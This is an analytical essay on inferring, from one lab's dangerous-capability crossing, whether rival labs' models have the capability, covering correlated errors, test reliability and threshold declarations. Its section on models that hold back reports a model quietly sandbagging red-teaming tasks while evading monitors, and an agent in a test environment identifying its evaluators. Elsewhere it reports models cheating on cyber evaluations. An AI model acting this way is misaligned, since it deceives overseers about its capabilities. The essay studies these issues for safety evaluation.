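All these comparisons use public models, and companies finish models well before they release them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that the best models inside OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly well ahead of Z.ai's and Moonshot's. American companies often take months to release a finished model, and the Chinese labs meanwhile keep improving theirs.

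Suppose an American company holds a finished model back for three months and a Chinese company releases its own after one month. If the Chinese model comes out four months after the American model it matches, its developer finished it six months later:

4 + 3 − 1 = 6

The gap between two companies' public models matches the gap between their best models only if both companies wait equally long before release. Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too low because of unreleased models and tuning to public benchmarks.

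Outsiders overstate the gap between two labs when they compare one lab's internal model with the other's public one. If lab A announces that an unreleased model crossed a threshold, lab B's best public model may already be months old, and its newest internal model could be much closer to A's. A forecast for lab B's untested runs should therefore start from an estimate of B's progress since its last release.

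### The same recipe with different random seeds

Two labs with the same methods, data and compute would still get different models, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training data. The variation among runs that differ only in their seed is therefore the minimum to expect between different labs' models.

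That variation can be tiny on a general test and very large on a narrow skill. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test for the task. But on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor" (it does not), their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

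The results can also fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on artificial tasks and tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training. The models succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, with few results in between. The share of successful seeds changed gradually with model size, even where a single series of runs seemed to show a sudden breakthrough.

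A bell curve describes such results badly because it puts most runs near the average. Suppose a capability is equally likely to be hard to learn, in which case 10% of runs with a given recipe acquire it, or easier, in which case 60% do. An untested run then has a 35% chance of having the capability. If another run with the same recipe has it, the chance rises to 53%. More successes would raise the chance further, but never above 60%, even though the recipes are identical.

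Nobody knows how much luck affects the results of frontier pretraining runs, because they cost too much to repeat just to measure it. Mertens and colleagues mention "a general uncertainty of training outcomes" as one possible source of their model effects, but they can't separate it from deliberate choices with their data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so a company can try several times and keep the best result. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of producing the capability, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing it at least once.

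## How strongly developers' results move together

In the worked examples, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and affected the answer more than any other input. It measures how much one lab beating its forecast raises the chance that another will beat its own. ρ depends on how unsure the forecaster was about shared progress, so it can't be calculated from the share of past variation that came from shared progress.

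*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Much of that correlation reflects progress across the whole field, which forecasters already allow for, so only their remaining uncertainty about that progress raises ρ.

### Why rivals tend to beat forecasts together

Published methods are an obvious cause of developers' results moving together. Reasoning models spread from OpenAI to Google in about six months, so a forecaster who hadn't expected them would have underestimated both companies. Once everyone's trend line reflects a method's effect, the method no longer adds to ρ.

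Shared training data should have a similar effect. Labs use much of the same public text and code, so if models learn a skill from it better than expected, several labs' models improve at that skill. The evidence is indirect. Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, which shared data would help to explain.

Similar hardware probably matters less for ρ than for progress itself. Chipmakers announce new chips before labs train on them, so forecasters can allow for the improvement, although a delay at a common supplier could still surprise several labs at once. Forecasts should also account for known differences in how much hardware labs have, which can be very large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

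Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. Epoch AI suggests that talent may help companies with little compute keep up, but this effect is hard to measure because a model's published details don't show what its developer learned from new employees.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to a September 2026 advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese developers have distilled American models. DeepSeek and Moonshot both used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which could make their models more similar to each other as well as to the American ones.

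The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but it puzzlingly lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out months after R1 first appeared. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says instead that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If so, a company that distills other models still has to do much of the work itself, and may do it better or worse than expected.

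Epoch AI examined companies' spending for signs of copying. A company that learns from frontier developers should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of its research compute should go to final training runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, and the comparison covered only three companies, so the result was inconclusive.

Distillation also takes time, because a rival can't copy a model before it has access to it. After release, though, lab B can pick up gains that were originally specific to lab A. Suppose the shared component has a variance of 8, A's own effects also have a variance of 8, and B's next model captures 30% of A's own effects. The fraction of A's surprise that carries over to B then rises from 0.5 to

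(8 + 0.3 × 8) / 16 = 0.65

### Why one lab can pull ahead alone

Secret techniques make developers' results move together less. OpenAI had reasoning models to itself for a while, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence about its faster research to avoid helping rivals. Outsiders often learn about a secret technique only after other labs have copied it, so the public record probably understates how often a lab succeeds because of something the others lack.

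Training priorities are easier to observe. Amin compared models' science scores with what their coding scores would predict. DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the prediction to 4.7 points below it over four releases, which suggests a shift towards coding. Anthropic's models moved back and forth. Two labs could therefore make the same general progress while only one gets much better at hacking.

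### Models that choose the same wrong answers

Two experiments from 2025 provide much of the evidence that different companies' models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
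|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random guessing, because two unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong answer. Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy made a bigger difference than sharing a company. In the regression, two models from different companies agree about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models.

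Outsiders may not know how closely two models are related. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy, because good models agree often simply by both being right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). At 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%. Their measure is

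similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

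Even after correcting for accuracy, the measure can be high because models find the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 10% chance on each hard one. Two models with otherwise unrelated errors would each score about 50%, but they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In its simple right-or-wrong form, the measure would be (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.64, even though neither model influenced the other.

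*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reexamined both studies using a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty shrank most of the excess agreement and made some slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend, but it could still explain much of the overall level of similarity.

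The correction can also remove too much. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues compared them only with each other, because the method attributed their shared errors to hard questions. The correlation reappeared when other companies' models were added. Models on Hugging Face also formed clusters that matched their origins better than their subject strengths, which is evidence of real common influences.

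Models from different families may share only moderately fewer errors than models from the same family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). The correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

### The same overlap on agent tasks

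Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for a long attack, but studies from 2026 also found overlapping failures in longer tasks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 48 programs good enough to include. In 429 of a million test cases, at least two programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

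Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of program versions from different agents, because many versions never failed. Both versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of those pairs (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent. Most failures came from two of the program's 15 conditions, where many agents used the wrong circle in a geometric calculation. One difficult part of a program can therefore account for much of the apparent similarity, and the experiment covers only one program.

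*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 problems and failed on the same 51. In a typical pair of the 16 strongest entries, the better one solved 93.5% of the problems the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected from their scores alone. But each entry combines a model with other software, and some models appear in several entries, so this is not a clean comparison between labs.

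*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) classified failures in 6,028 agent runs on 45 benchmarks, using models from three labs. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests were the main problems for all three labs' models. But GPT-5.4 was quicker to give up on difficult tasks, while Claude models usually kept a steady pace.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended tasks such as maths and coding, all models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

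### Shared mistakes and shared surprises

All these studies compare models question by question or task by task, whereas ρ concerns a model's overall level relative to its forecast. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and forecasters expect models from labs A and B to solve 60 each. If A's model solves the easiest 70 and B's solves the easiest 55, B's model fails every task that A's fails, yet A's beats its forecast by 10 tasks while B's falls short by 5.

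Conversely, both labs can beat their forecasts by the same amount even when their models' failures overlap no more than chance would predict. For example, each model might solve a different random selection of 70 tasks.

The studies support the narrower conclusion that tasks that are hard for one lab's models are usually hard for another's. This is a reason to count uncertainty about a dangerous task's difficulty in the shared component, as in the earlier example of an attack whose difficulty nobody knew. Jo and colleagues remove the effect of difficulty because they want to know whether models are unusually alike, but someone judging untested runs should leave it in.

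### How to measure ρ directly

A direct estimate would compare how far different labs' models departed from their forecasts in the same period:

1. Forecast each lab's next flagship model from its expected date, its compute and the lab's past results.
2. After testing, subtract the forecast from the result and convert the difference into months.
3. Pair the labs' differences from the same quarter or half-year.
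4. Calculate the correlation over many periods.

Suppose lab A's differences over four half-years are +5, +1, −2 and +4 months, and lab B's are +3, −1, 0 and +6. The products of the pairs add up to 38, and the squares add up to 46 for each lab, so the estimate of ρ is 38/46, or 0.83. The usual correlation formula gives 0.73 because it first subtracts each lab's average, here 2 months. But if forecasters consistently underestimated both labs by 2 months, that is a shared error and should count.

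The forecasts also have to use only what was known at the time. A trend line drawn afterwards passes through the middle of the results, so it removes much of the error that labs shared. For example, a line that bends at April 2024, when progress sped up, would hide the six-month error in a forecast that assumed the old pace.

Epoch AI publishes a table of ECI scores with each model's developer, release date and uncertainty interval, and its training compute where known. A researcher could use it to reconstruct past forecasts, but the record is still short. With eight half-years of data and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9. Adding labs would be of limited help because their data would cover the same eight periods. The near-simultaneous cyber gains at Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026 would count as only one pair of differences.

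Noisy tests make the estimate of ρ too low. If σ is 4 months and each score has an independent measurement error of 3 months, a true ρ of 0.5 appears as 0.32. If all models have seen the test questions in training, their scores share an error that can make the estimate too high.

### Predicting one lab from the others

For each of four labs, Amin fitted a line relating science scores to coding scores at all the other labs, then used it to predict that lab's science scores from its coding scores. The average error was 6.5 percentage points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic, and 9.2 overall.

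These errors don't measure ρ, because each prediction starts from the lab's own coding score, which already largely shows whether its model is unusually good. They are more relevant to a finished model that has scores on ordinary benchmarks but hasn't been tested for dangerous capabilities. Even then, part of the error may come from how the models were tested. Giving GPT-5.4 more compute to answer moved it 7.8 points relative to the line, nearly as much as the average error across labs.

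The same design could test ρ by using one lab's departure from forecast to predict another's in the same period. The typical error would be √(1 − ρ²) times the error from always predicting no departure. That is a reduction of only 13% at ρ = 0.5 and 40% at ρ = 0.8, so distinguishing a moderate correlation from none would take many releases.

### A plausible range for ρ

In the meantime, forecasters can estimate ρ from their uncertainty about shared progress and about the differences between developers. Flagship models in spring 2026 differed by a standard deviation of about 1.5 months, while the wider set of models that Mertens and colleagues studied suggests about 5 months. The table shows the resulting ρ for different degrees of uncertainty about shared progress.

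| Uncertainty about shared progress | ρ if labs differ by 1.5 months | ρ if labs differ by 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 3 months | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 5 months | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The bottom row is realistic for forecasts made a year ahead, since changes in the pace of progress have shifted such forecasts by five or six months. The top row is closer to a forecast made just before release, when most of the shared progress is already visible in rivals' recent models. The first column also includes uncertainty about how difficult a dangerous task is, so ρ can be high even for a forecast made the day before the test.

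## How reliable the measurement behind a crossing is

Any inference from lab A's crossing starts from its test score, which can be wrong even if ρ is known exactly. The model in months allows for measurement error, but it assumes that the error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it and is independent between labs. Real tests often break both assumptions. They probably miss capabilities more often than they exaggerate them, and a flaw in a widely used test affects the score of every lab that uses it.

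### Ten attempts leave a wide range

A simulated attack on a whole network takes a lot of computing, so evaluators often give a model only about ten attempts. Suppose it succeeds in 3 of 10. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 11% and 61%. (The posterior is a beta distribution whose parameters are the successes plus one and the failures plus one.) Even after 0 successes in 10, there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 24%.

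Differences between labs' models can be mostly due to chance. According to gentic.news, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, which gives a probability of only 68% that Mythos Preview was more reliable. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives a probability of about 90% that it was better than the earlier version.

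Chance matters even more if any full success counts as a crossing. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If two labs each test an identical model like this, there is a 45% chance that only one crosses. A forecaster could easily mistake that difference for something special about the lab whose model crossed.

Repeating the same task reduces only part of the error in an estimate of a model's average success rate. Suppose a model's success rate averages 50% across company networks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points from one network to another. The standard error of an estimate of that average is 32 points with twelve attempts at a single network, and 14 points with one attempt at each of twelve networks.

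Many published results come without such a range. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the usual practice as reporting a single score and treating the highest number as the best. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that evaluators commonly analyse an AI judge's grades without correcting for the judge's mistakes.

Published ranges can also be too narrow. OpenAI computes the intervals in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems, and warns that this can understate the uncertainty when there are few problems. If a model succeeded in all 12 attempts, resampling always gives 100%, but a beta distribution for the same result gives a 5% chance that the true rate is below 79%.

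AISI has built two tools for these problems. HiBayES analyses finished tests with a hierarchical Bayesian model, much like the one for labs and runs. The model groups attempts by task and tasks into wider groups, so the estimate for a task with few attempts draws on results from similar tasks. The newer tool, optstop, stops repeating a task once the 97% credible interval is narrow enough, or once further attempts have stopped narrowing it. In nine trial settings with public benchmarks, it would have cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from those of the full tests by 0.6 percentage points on average.

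Stopping a test early is risky when success is rare. A model that breaks into a network once in a hundred attempts may already be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. For success rates below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, but Pilditch checked this safeguard separately. An evaluator who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% sure that a model's rate is below 1%. Some tasks cost hundreds of dollars per attempt, so few evaluators will run that many attempts at a long attack.

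### Tests miss capabilities more often than they invent them

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts and computing budget to bring out everything a model can do. When it falls short, the score is too low. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, fixed budgets such as AISI's token cap can cause this, especially with newer models, and some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Technical faults can have the same effect. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, when the product apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, where before it had worked through long chains of searches and calculations. On the affected biology questions, it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI treats its own results as lower bounds, since better prompts, further training or more time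 could bring out more capability.

Some errors raise scores instead. A model with web access may look up an answer it was supposed to work out. OpenAI's reported score for o3 on a test about laboratory protocols fell from 43% after the company removed more such cases. AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. An evaluator who checks only whether the model reached its goal could mistake cheating for skill. But scores are probably too low more often than too high, because many things can stop a model from showing what it can do, and a long attack is hard to complete by accident.

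Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, work out how often tests would miss a crossing. They place dangers on a single scale, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. A sensitivity rate r says how thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale. If the threshold is at y* and the model's true level is y, the chance of missing the crossing is

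exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

With a constant rate r, the probability of a miss is e^(−r × (y − y*)). At r = 0.5, tests miss a model one level above the threshold 61% of the time, but a model five levels above it only 8% of the time. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is not just over the threshold.

Bova and colleagues show that evaluators can be much more likely to miss a crossing when they lack tests for dangers beyond the threshold. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With the less thorough of two sets of tests, evaluators have still not detected the crossing in just under 10% of cases when models reach level 10. This rises to 40% if coverage drops sharply above level 6 because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. It exceeds 80% if the threshold is also higher, in the poorly covered part of the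 scale. Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce such gaps, because companies in a race spend less on new tests.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that real sensitivity rates are hard to infer from published evaluations. Their model has no false alarms. The table adds false alarms to the earlier two-lab example, in which an untested run at lab B starts with a 45% chance of crossing.

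| Quality of lab A's test | B's probability if A tests positive | B's probability if A tests clean |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 72% | 23% |
| Misses 40% of capable models | 72% | 35% |
| Wrongly flags 10% of incapable models | 67% | 23% |
| Both errors | 64% | 36% |

Misses weaken the reassurance from a clean result. They don't weaken a positive result at all, as long as they are equally common whether or not progress is shared, because they then make positive results rarer by the same factor in both cases, and that factor cancels out of the likelihood ratio. False alarms do the opposite. If tests mostly err by missing capabilities, a forecaster should give crossings nearly full weight and discount clean results heavily.

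The same applies when comparing two labs' results. If lab A's model crossed the threshold with a budget of 100 million tokens and lab B's fell short with 2.5 million, the difference may come from the budget, so it is poor evidence that lab A has any other advantage.

### Models that hold back

A model can also score below its ability because it does not try. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This doesn't prove that the model would hold back in a test for a capability threshold, but the same behaviour there would produce a result that showed no crossing and that nobody had reason to question.

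Models can also gather clues that they are in a test. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI has also compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

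A more capable model may be better at recognising a test and hiding what it can do, so the miss rate could rise with capability. In the detection formula, by contrast, a model far above the threshold is easy to catch. If tests missed 80% of capable models instead of 40%, a clean result at lab A would lower the probability for lab B only from 45% to 42%. Labs that train their models in similar ways may also produce models that hold back in similar ways, so several clean results could all be wrong for the same reason.

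### Whether the test measures the danger

A precise score can still be a poor guide to real harm. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Older flaws may be easier partly because descriptions of them are in the training data. Other labs' scores on the original test may be too high for the same reason.

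The gap is wider in biology. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but most of its tests consist of biology questions. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent rated its knowledge close to a specialist's. They thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back someone with moderate experience by months.

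AISI tried to make its cyber test more realistic with Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

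The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so chance is no longer the main concern. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The network also had no security team watching it, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Switching off safeguards is right for a capability test, since a rival's model may have weaker ones. The head start and the lack of a security team make the result weaker evidence about real networks, and repeating the test under the same conditions would not fix that.

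The head start may matter less when comparing models with each other than when checking them against a fixed threshold. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If it had the same extra access, the access alone was not enough, and the newer models are much better at this task. It is less clear whether they would have crossed a fixed threshold without the head start. The second Astra model's success doesn't help settle this if both models benefited from the same mistake.

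### Crossings declared as a precaution

Developers sometimes announce a crossing without a score above the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It reasoned that earlier models had been close, the new one was slightly better, and a series of small steps could eventually cross the threshold.

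The scores behind that decision were mixed. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged one and a half. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It beat the other models on laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert.

A precautionary declaration is evidence that the developer couldn't rule the capability out. How strongly it suggests that the model has the capability depends on how often the developer would declare a crossing for a model that lacks it. Suppose a very cautious company would declare a crossing for 95% of capable models and 50% of incapable ones, and a less cautious company would do so for 80% and 10%. In the two-lab example, a declaration from the cautious company raises lab B's probability from 45% to 53%, and one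 from the less cautious company raises it to 66%. If the cautious company declares nothing, the probability falls to 26%, so its silence is more informative than its declaration. If the less cautious company declares nothing, the probability falls to 30%.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra changed as the evidence did. Before release, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level, its highest for cyber capability. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that when the model came out, it was the company's first to reach that level. It had found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems without human help. A forecaster should treat the later statement as mostly replacing the earlier one, not as a second crossing, because both concern the same model and probably rest on some of the same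 tests.

### One company's crossing may not count at another

Companies also set and define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds enough to the expected harm from serious attacks. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic dropped cyber from its list of thresholds in February 2026, though it still runs the tests.

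Whether a model crosses a threshold based on harm also depends on how the company releases it, so two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from a success, then adjusting the result for the kind of access. Restricted access lowers the figure, while open weights can raise it because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

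Before using one company's crossing to judge another's model, a forecaster has to convert it into a statement about capability. In the model in months, this means moving the threshold. Suppose lab A's model scores 1 month above A's own threshold, but the regulator's threshold is 3 months higher than A's. With a perfect test, ρ = 0.5 and the usual forecasts, lab B's model has a 39% chance of exceeding A's threshold and a 12% chance of exceeding the regulator's. The lack of an announcement also needs interpreting. A company with no cyber threshold can't announce that a model has crossed it, so its silence can't be counted as a negative test result.

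Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a common way of measuring them. They offer a method with provisional numbers for cyber, but found too little evidence to set a defensible threshold for biology.

### When every lab's test has the same error

If labs used the same tests, their results would be easier to compare, but they would also all have the same errors. The next table uses the earlier model in months, with the usual inputs and a measurement error of 3 months. It assumes that every lab that has tested its AI model finds it 5 months above the threshold, and shows the probability that another lab's untested model has the capability.

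| Labs with positive results | Each test has its own error | All tests have the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 5 | 79% | 55% |
| Very many | 96% | 59% |

Independent errors average out, so each new result helps to show how far the field has progressed. But if a test is three months too easy, every lab's results share that error, so it doesn't average out and agreement between labs can't reveal it. In this example, no number of positive results can raise the probability above 59%.

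The same error can make a wrong inference look right. Suppose lab A's model has a 5-month margin, and a regulator checks the inference by giving the same test to lab B. B's model has a 75% chance of scoring above the threshold but, before that test, only a 45% chance of really having the capability. The regulator would often take a crossing at B as confirmation, although part of the agreement comes from the test's error.

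These errors are plausible. Labs often report scores on the same public benchmarks, and AISI expects to test models from other labs after its work on Zero Energy. If it uses the same network without correcting the set-up error, all of those models will get the same head start. Like errors in METR's human task times, this would hardly affect comparisons between labs, but it would matter for judging whether any of the models can break into a real company.

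### What a second evaluator adds

After a crossing, evaluators can retest lab A's model or test a model from another lab. The table compares these options, starting from a single 5-month margin at lab A. It uses the same inputs and assumes separate errors except where stated.

| Further evidence | A's model has the capability | An untested rival's model has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 45% |
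| Second evaluator gets the same score for A | 96% | 51% |
| Same, but half of the error variance is common to both tests | 89% | 48% |
| Second evaluator finds A's model exactly on its forecast | 53% | 34% |
| Lab B's model also scores 5 months above the threshold | 89% | 60% |

Retesting A's model is the best way to learn about that model, but it is less informative about rivals. Even if perfect measurement confirmed the 5-month margin, a rival's probability would rise only to 61%, because A could still have succeeded for reasons specific to A. A result from lab B helps with both that uncertainty and the error in the first test.

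How much a retest helps depends on how it differs from the first test. If the first result rests on three successes in ten attempts, more attempts will help, but if the concern is how a simulated network was set up, the second evaluator needs a different network. A joint test by two institutes, such as the British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, adds expertise but produces only one result.

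Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% in simulated network attacks (94% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (85% for Sol), and 52% in avoiding detection (51% for Sol). Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

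That supports AISI's finding of a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves more doubt about the hardest targets, which are part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. The evaluators may simply mean different things by "hardened". Their errors may not be fully independent, since AISI and Irregular have worked together on how token budgets affect cyber tests. For an untested rival, the two sets of results are better evidence of strong attacking skills than of an ability to defeat well-defended systems.

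## What happened after past crossings in biology and cyber

Several models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds since the spring of 2025, and in some cases outsiders later learned how rival companies' models compared. These cases are a rough check on the calculations.

| Date | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology: Anthropic switches on stricter safeguards as a precaution |
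| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology: OpenAI applies its High level as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Biology: Google says the model may have reached a warning threshold |
| February 2026 | An OpenAI model | Cyber: OpenAI releases its first model treated as High |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Cyber: first model to complete AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" |
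| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Cyber: completes The Last Ones |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cyber: first model to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Cyber: completes The Last Ones once in ten attempts |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber: OpenAI says the model has reached its Critical level |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber: AISI reports that both broke into its "Zero Energy" network |

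A rival whose model crosses the threshold later may already have had the capability at the time of the first crossing, or may have caught up since. Only the first case directly confirms the inference, because the estimate is about the runs that existed when the first model crossed.

### Three biology declarations in ten weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combine tighter security for the model's parameters with stronger filters to stop it from helping with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed these safeguards, but couldn't rule it out. On 18 June 2025 OpenAI said it expected successors of its o3 model to reach its High level in biology, and four weeks later it applied that level to ChatGPT agent. Google made its statement about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the start of August.

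Two rivals followed within ten weeks, which fits the inference, but a well-informed forecaster would have expected OpenAI to follow anyway because its earlier models were already close to High. Suppose the forecaster already gave OpenAI's next model a 90% chance of having the capability, as in the earlier high-prior example. A declaration from a very cautious company, which would also flag half of all incapable models, raises that to only 91%.

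OpenAI's declaration is also a weak check, because it too was precautionary. If OpenAI was equally cautious, a forecaster who gave its model a 91% chance of having the capability should have put the chance of a declaration at 91%, and a forecaster who gave the model only a 45% chance should still have put the chance of a declaration at 70%. The declaration therefore favours the higher estimate by a ratio of only 1.3.

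Some test scores suggest that OpenAI's models had acquired parts of the capability much earlier. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, released in 2024. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in print, every model beat the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts, which was 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. If the threshold had been the average human score on the virology test, OpenAI would have crossed it a year before Anthropic's announcement.

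The dates in the summer of 2025 therefore probably reflect release schedules and growing caution at least as much as new abilities. Anthropic's decision may also have made it easier for rivals to make similar declarations, so the declarations could have clustered even without a common jump in capability.

No Chinese developer appears among the biology declarations. Their absence is hard to interpret, because a company without a biology threshold has nothing to declare. The measured lag of open-weight models on hacking tests can't be used to estimate a lag in biology either. AISI warned that its comparison covered only cyber and did not support conclusions about other capabilities.

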